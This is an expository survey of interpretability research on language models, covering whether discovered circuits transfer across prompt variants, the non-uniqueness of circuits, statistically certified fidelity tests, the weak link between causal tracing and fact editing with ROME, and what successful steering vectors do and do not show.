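Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well circuits found on one variant of a task work on others. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of items or the kind of words. In entity binding, for example, the model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to output what box D contains. For each variant, they estimated the effect of patching every connection and kept the top 5 percent as the circuit. They then ran each circuit on other variants and measured how much of the full model's logit difference it recovered. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the new variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

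| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Some of the failures on that task were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item recovered 93 percent of the logit difference on those questions but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so stability varies by task and has to be tested separately for each one.

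A good score on a varied set of prompts does not solve the problem, because the circuit may combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding prompts in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone (0.92 and 0.60). Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of these separate circuits, so the search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

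Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, and the two groups shared almost no connections. They argue that a circuit covering every template for a task may be impossible to find, because a task has countless templates.

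This conclusion depends on treating different connections as different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give evidence against doing so in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model sees a series of words, then the start of the same series again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 percent for circuits from different bands.

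The small difference seemed to have little to do with word frequency. Connections found for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. The connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers also trained small transformers that did use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

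Bayat Makou and colleagues still found one failure of transfer. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1 percent on more common ones, but circuits from more common words scored only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. They attribute this to the circuits from rarer words being larger. A difference in size can't explain the one-way transfers found by Rai and colleagues, who kept all their circuits the same size. Changing word frequency is also a milder test than changing a prompt's structure.

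Minor rewording may matter less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text. In one test, circuits found with the original and reworded instructions shared 74.9 percent of their connections, more than the 65 to 70 percent shared by circuits found on two halves of the same data.

A circuit can also be stable because it is involved in almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for every prompt in six tasks. With attention heads and whole MLP layers as components, a median of 88.6 percent of the components in each prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of that task's circuits. But zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely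 of the same MLP layers. Such components resemble the RNA polymerase in a bacterium, which is needed to make every protein but doesn't explain how the proteins differ.

Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Zeroing them impaired their own task far more than other tasks, but a median of only 3.9 percent of the neurons recurred. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a middle case, using learned features. Its graphs for concepts such as sentiment varied over 100 prompts, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A researcher could reasonably expect those features to matter on a new prompt, but has much less reason to expect this of the rest of the graph.

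### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits also differ when the prompts stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the circuit-search settings on a single task in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 possible connections. Of these, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

Better search methods might reduce this variation, but they could not remove it if several circuits are equally correct. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as non-unique if a different circuit also reproduces the model's behaviour on a task to within a chosen tolerance. Nobody can check every candidate circuit in a large model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search much more thoroughly.

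One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

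They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. More than one algorithm can compute exclusive or. For example, one algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first or only the second is 1. An algorithm fits perfectly if swapping the values of the matching neurons between runs always has the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding values in the algorithm. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

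As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit that barely differs from the first. Many of the explanations can also be true together. If either of two components is enough for an output, "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both correct. The problem arises when someone calls one of them *the* mechanism. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist may accept several explanations if each can be used to predict and control the behaviour.

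However, the choice among them can matter for predictions about new prompts. Suppose A and B both supply the right name in active sentences, but only A does so in passive ones. A circuit containing just A and a circuit containing just B will both score perfectly on active sentences, so no test on those sentences can show which to prefer. But only the circuit containing A will work on passive sentences.

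### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that researchers claim only what their kind of evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. The table applies their scheme to a model that reads film reviews.

| Kind of evidence | What the researcher establishes | What it supports | What it leaves open |
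|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | A simple classifier can predict a review's sentiment from a layer's activations | Sentiment is readable at this layer | Whether the model uses it |
| Interventional | Overwriting the activations changes the output on average | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds on other text |
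| Counterfactual | For one particular review, different activations would have changed the output | The change would have altered this output | What would happen with other reviews |

Even the right kind of evidence may fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out the alternatives. In the case of the 85 perfect circuits, the evidence does not rule them out. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They sorted the claims partly by their verbs, such as "encodes", and suggest that this mismatch comes more from the field's unsettled vocabulary than from unreliable findings.

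The scheme guards well against assuming that a model uses a layer just because information can be read from it. Its distinction between interventions and counterfactuals is less convincing for neural networks. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, but a researcher can rerun the model on the same review with one activation changed, and the output is the counterfactual answer for that change. Uncertainty remains when the question is about a concept, such as what the model would have written had it "taken the review to be positive", because many different changes to the activations might count. The researcher also has to decide which other components to freeze.

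### Statistically certified tests

A more ordinary weakness of interventional evidence is that researchers test a limited number of prompts and often look at the results before deciding when to stop. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a procedure that accounts for this. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The researcher then estimates the average score over all those inputs and interventions.

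If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average lies within this distance of the observed one:

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

For 2,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, the distance is 0.030. The guarantee fails if the researcher checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks favourable, because each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. This makes the interval valid whenever the researcher stops, but increases the distance after 2,000 runs to 0.070.

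In a second method, which gives tighter intervals, the researcher imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 when betting against it. The researcher can therefore rule out any value against which the gambler has done so. When scores vary little, wrong values can be ruled out quickly. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this method reduced the distance after 2,000 runs to about 0.005.

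Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their normal activations in runs on altered prompts. The circuits recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 percent of the lost logit difference on average. A betting method needed 102 runs to certify that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90 percent, while a simpler method needed 1,875. Researchers can also concentrate testing on suspected failures, then weight the results so that they still describe the original population.

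The guarantee covers only the stated population. In an image classifier, one simplified version of the network agreed with the original 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Certification also does not single out a mechanism. The 3-head circuit recovered 96.4 percent, almost as much as the 13-head one, probably because the activations of its name movers already contain earlier heads' results. Asiaee acknowledges that the procedure addresses how precisely a quantity has been estimated, not whether it is the right quantity.

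### Tracing a fact and editing it

Many researchers look for the source of a behaviour because they hope to change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, in which they hid the subject of a fact with noise, then restored the model's normal states in different places to see where this best recovered the fact. Among the MLP layers, the early and middle ones had the largest effects on average, so the team edited facts there with a method called ROME.

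An MLP layer's last step multiplies its neurons' activations, k, by a matrix W. ROME changes the matrix slightly:

new output = Wk + u(c · k)

It chooses c so that c · k is large for one subject and small for others, and it chooses u so that the addition leads the model to give the new answer. After such an edit, a model might place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to make such edits in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and edited the fact separately at each of nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

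ROME's edits scored an average of 99 percent at layer 6, its usual location, and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

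Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. They tried erasing the old fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer when noise hid the subject. They also tried three other editing methods, two of which changed five layers at once. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variance. It helped most with the noisy inputs, which tracing also uses.

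Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing identified, and the correlation was 0.33. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps predict how well editing it will work, so the LLaDA result doesn't contradict theirs.

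*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared two ways of retraining AI agents to correct their mistakes, one limited to the layers that a causal analysis had picked out and the other without that limit. The paper calls localized editing "neither miracle nor mirage". It proposed two rules for predicting when localized editing would work, one of them based on how deep in the network the causal effect peaked, but both rules failed on new model families.

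### Why tracing and editing come apart

Tracing finds the activations that account for the difference between a run with information about the subject and a run without it, whereas editing requires only a place where a change would alter the answer. In Waters's terms, tracing is a search for actual difference makers, while editing can use a potential one, such as the weights that ROME changes.

Suppose three layers add their contributions to the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "Sweden", and all three contributions vanish when noise hides the subject. Editing any one of these layers can subtract 8 from this difference.

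| Layer | Normal contribution | Share recovered by restoring it | Total after editing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +4 | 80% | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | −3 |
| 7 | +1 | 20% | −3 |

Tracing correctly shows that most of the unedited total of +5 comes from layer 5. But the edit makes the model answer "Sweden" whichever layer it is applied to, because the later computation depends on the sum. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They find this surprising, since rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. The two findings are compatible, because an edit trained for a particular layer can produce output the next layers can use, whereas a moved layer cannot.

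Tracing may also have added little because nearly every edit succeeded, which would leave little variation to predict. The 94.7 percent of variance explained by the layer may then largely reflect the failures at the last layer. This is probably part of the explanation for ROME, but it is less plausible for the full set of methods and tasks, where the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average and tracing still added very little.

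Tracing itself may also be at fault. Noise can disrupt a network as well as remove information, as Zhang and Nanda found, and the better result with noisy inputs suggests that this mismatch matters a little. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero. Restoring a layer's output also shows that information about the fact passes through that layer, even if weights in earlier layers supplied it. Tracing would then be a poor guide to where a fact is stored. This explanation is compatible with the one in terms of actual and potential difference makers.

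### What successful steering shows

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text, such as negative reviews, from the average on another, such as positive reviews. Even if adding v makes the model write more cheerfully, v may not be how the model represents sentiment.

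Steering a neuron can change a model's output even if the neuron plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Suppose a layer has two neurons, x and y. On positive reviews x is +1, on negative ones it is −1, and y is 0 on both. Later layers set the logit of "great" minus the logit of "awful" to x + 4y. Adding 1 to y raises this difference by 4, twice as much as changing x from −1 to +1. Y accounts for none of the model's normal judgements, since it is always 0 on these reviews, but it would look like the better candidate for sentiment if we compared only the sizes of these effects.

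Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that steering can work equally well in many places. They studied Alpaca-7B, an early model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they chose the 16 heads from which a classifier could best tell true answers from false ones. Shifting each head's output by its average difference between true and false answers made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads was much less effective, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

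They then trained the best vector for each set of heads instead of using the average difference. With trained vectors, the chosen heads did about as well as all the heads together, but in many cases random sets of 16 heads did too. Of 24 heads tried individually, five did as well as all the heads together, and none of those five distinguished true answers from false ones well. The chosen heads' original advantage had come largely from how the vectors were made.

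The experiment tests one behaviour in one model, and a head where truth is hard to read might still contribute to truthful answers in normal runs. The trained vectors also contain information from the labelled answers used to train them, so steering a head can introduce information that the head did not carry before. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a location cannot be inferred from successful steering, but weak evidence about where the model normally handles truth.

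A steering vector's success does not confirm the circuit it was built from. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds a circuit in Gemma-2-2B and averages the directions of its features to make a steering vector. When the researchers repeated the search with different examples, the two circuits shared only 58 to 77 percent of their connections, depending on the task. Yet the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97) and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Averaging hides the differences between the circuits, so the vectors would have worked about equally well whichever circuit was right.

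Joshi and colleagues conclude that steering identifies a "control handle". To show that the direction is also a variable the model uses, they ask for evidence that it works on other kinds of text, affects little besides the intended concept, and combines predictably with the model's other computations. Swapping the direction's value between ordinary runs is a more direct check. In the two-neuron example, swapping y between a positive and a negative review changes nothing, while swapping x changes the difference by 2. A trained direction may mix x and y, so the researcher also has to rule out a dormant pathway. Someone who only wants more cheerful reviews can skip these checks and use y, as long as it keeps working on the text they care about.
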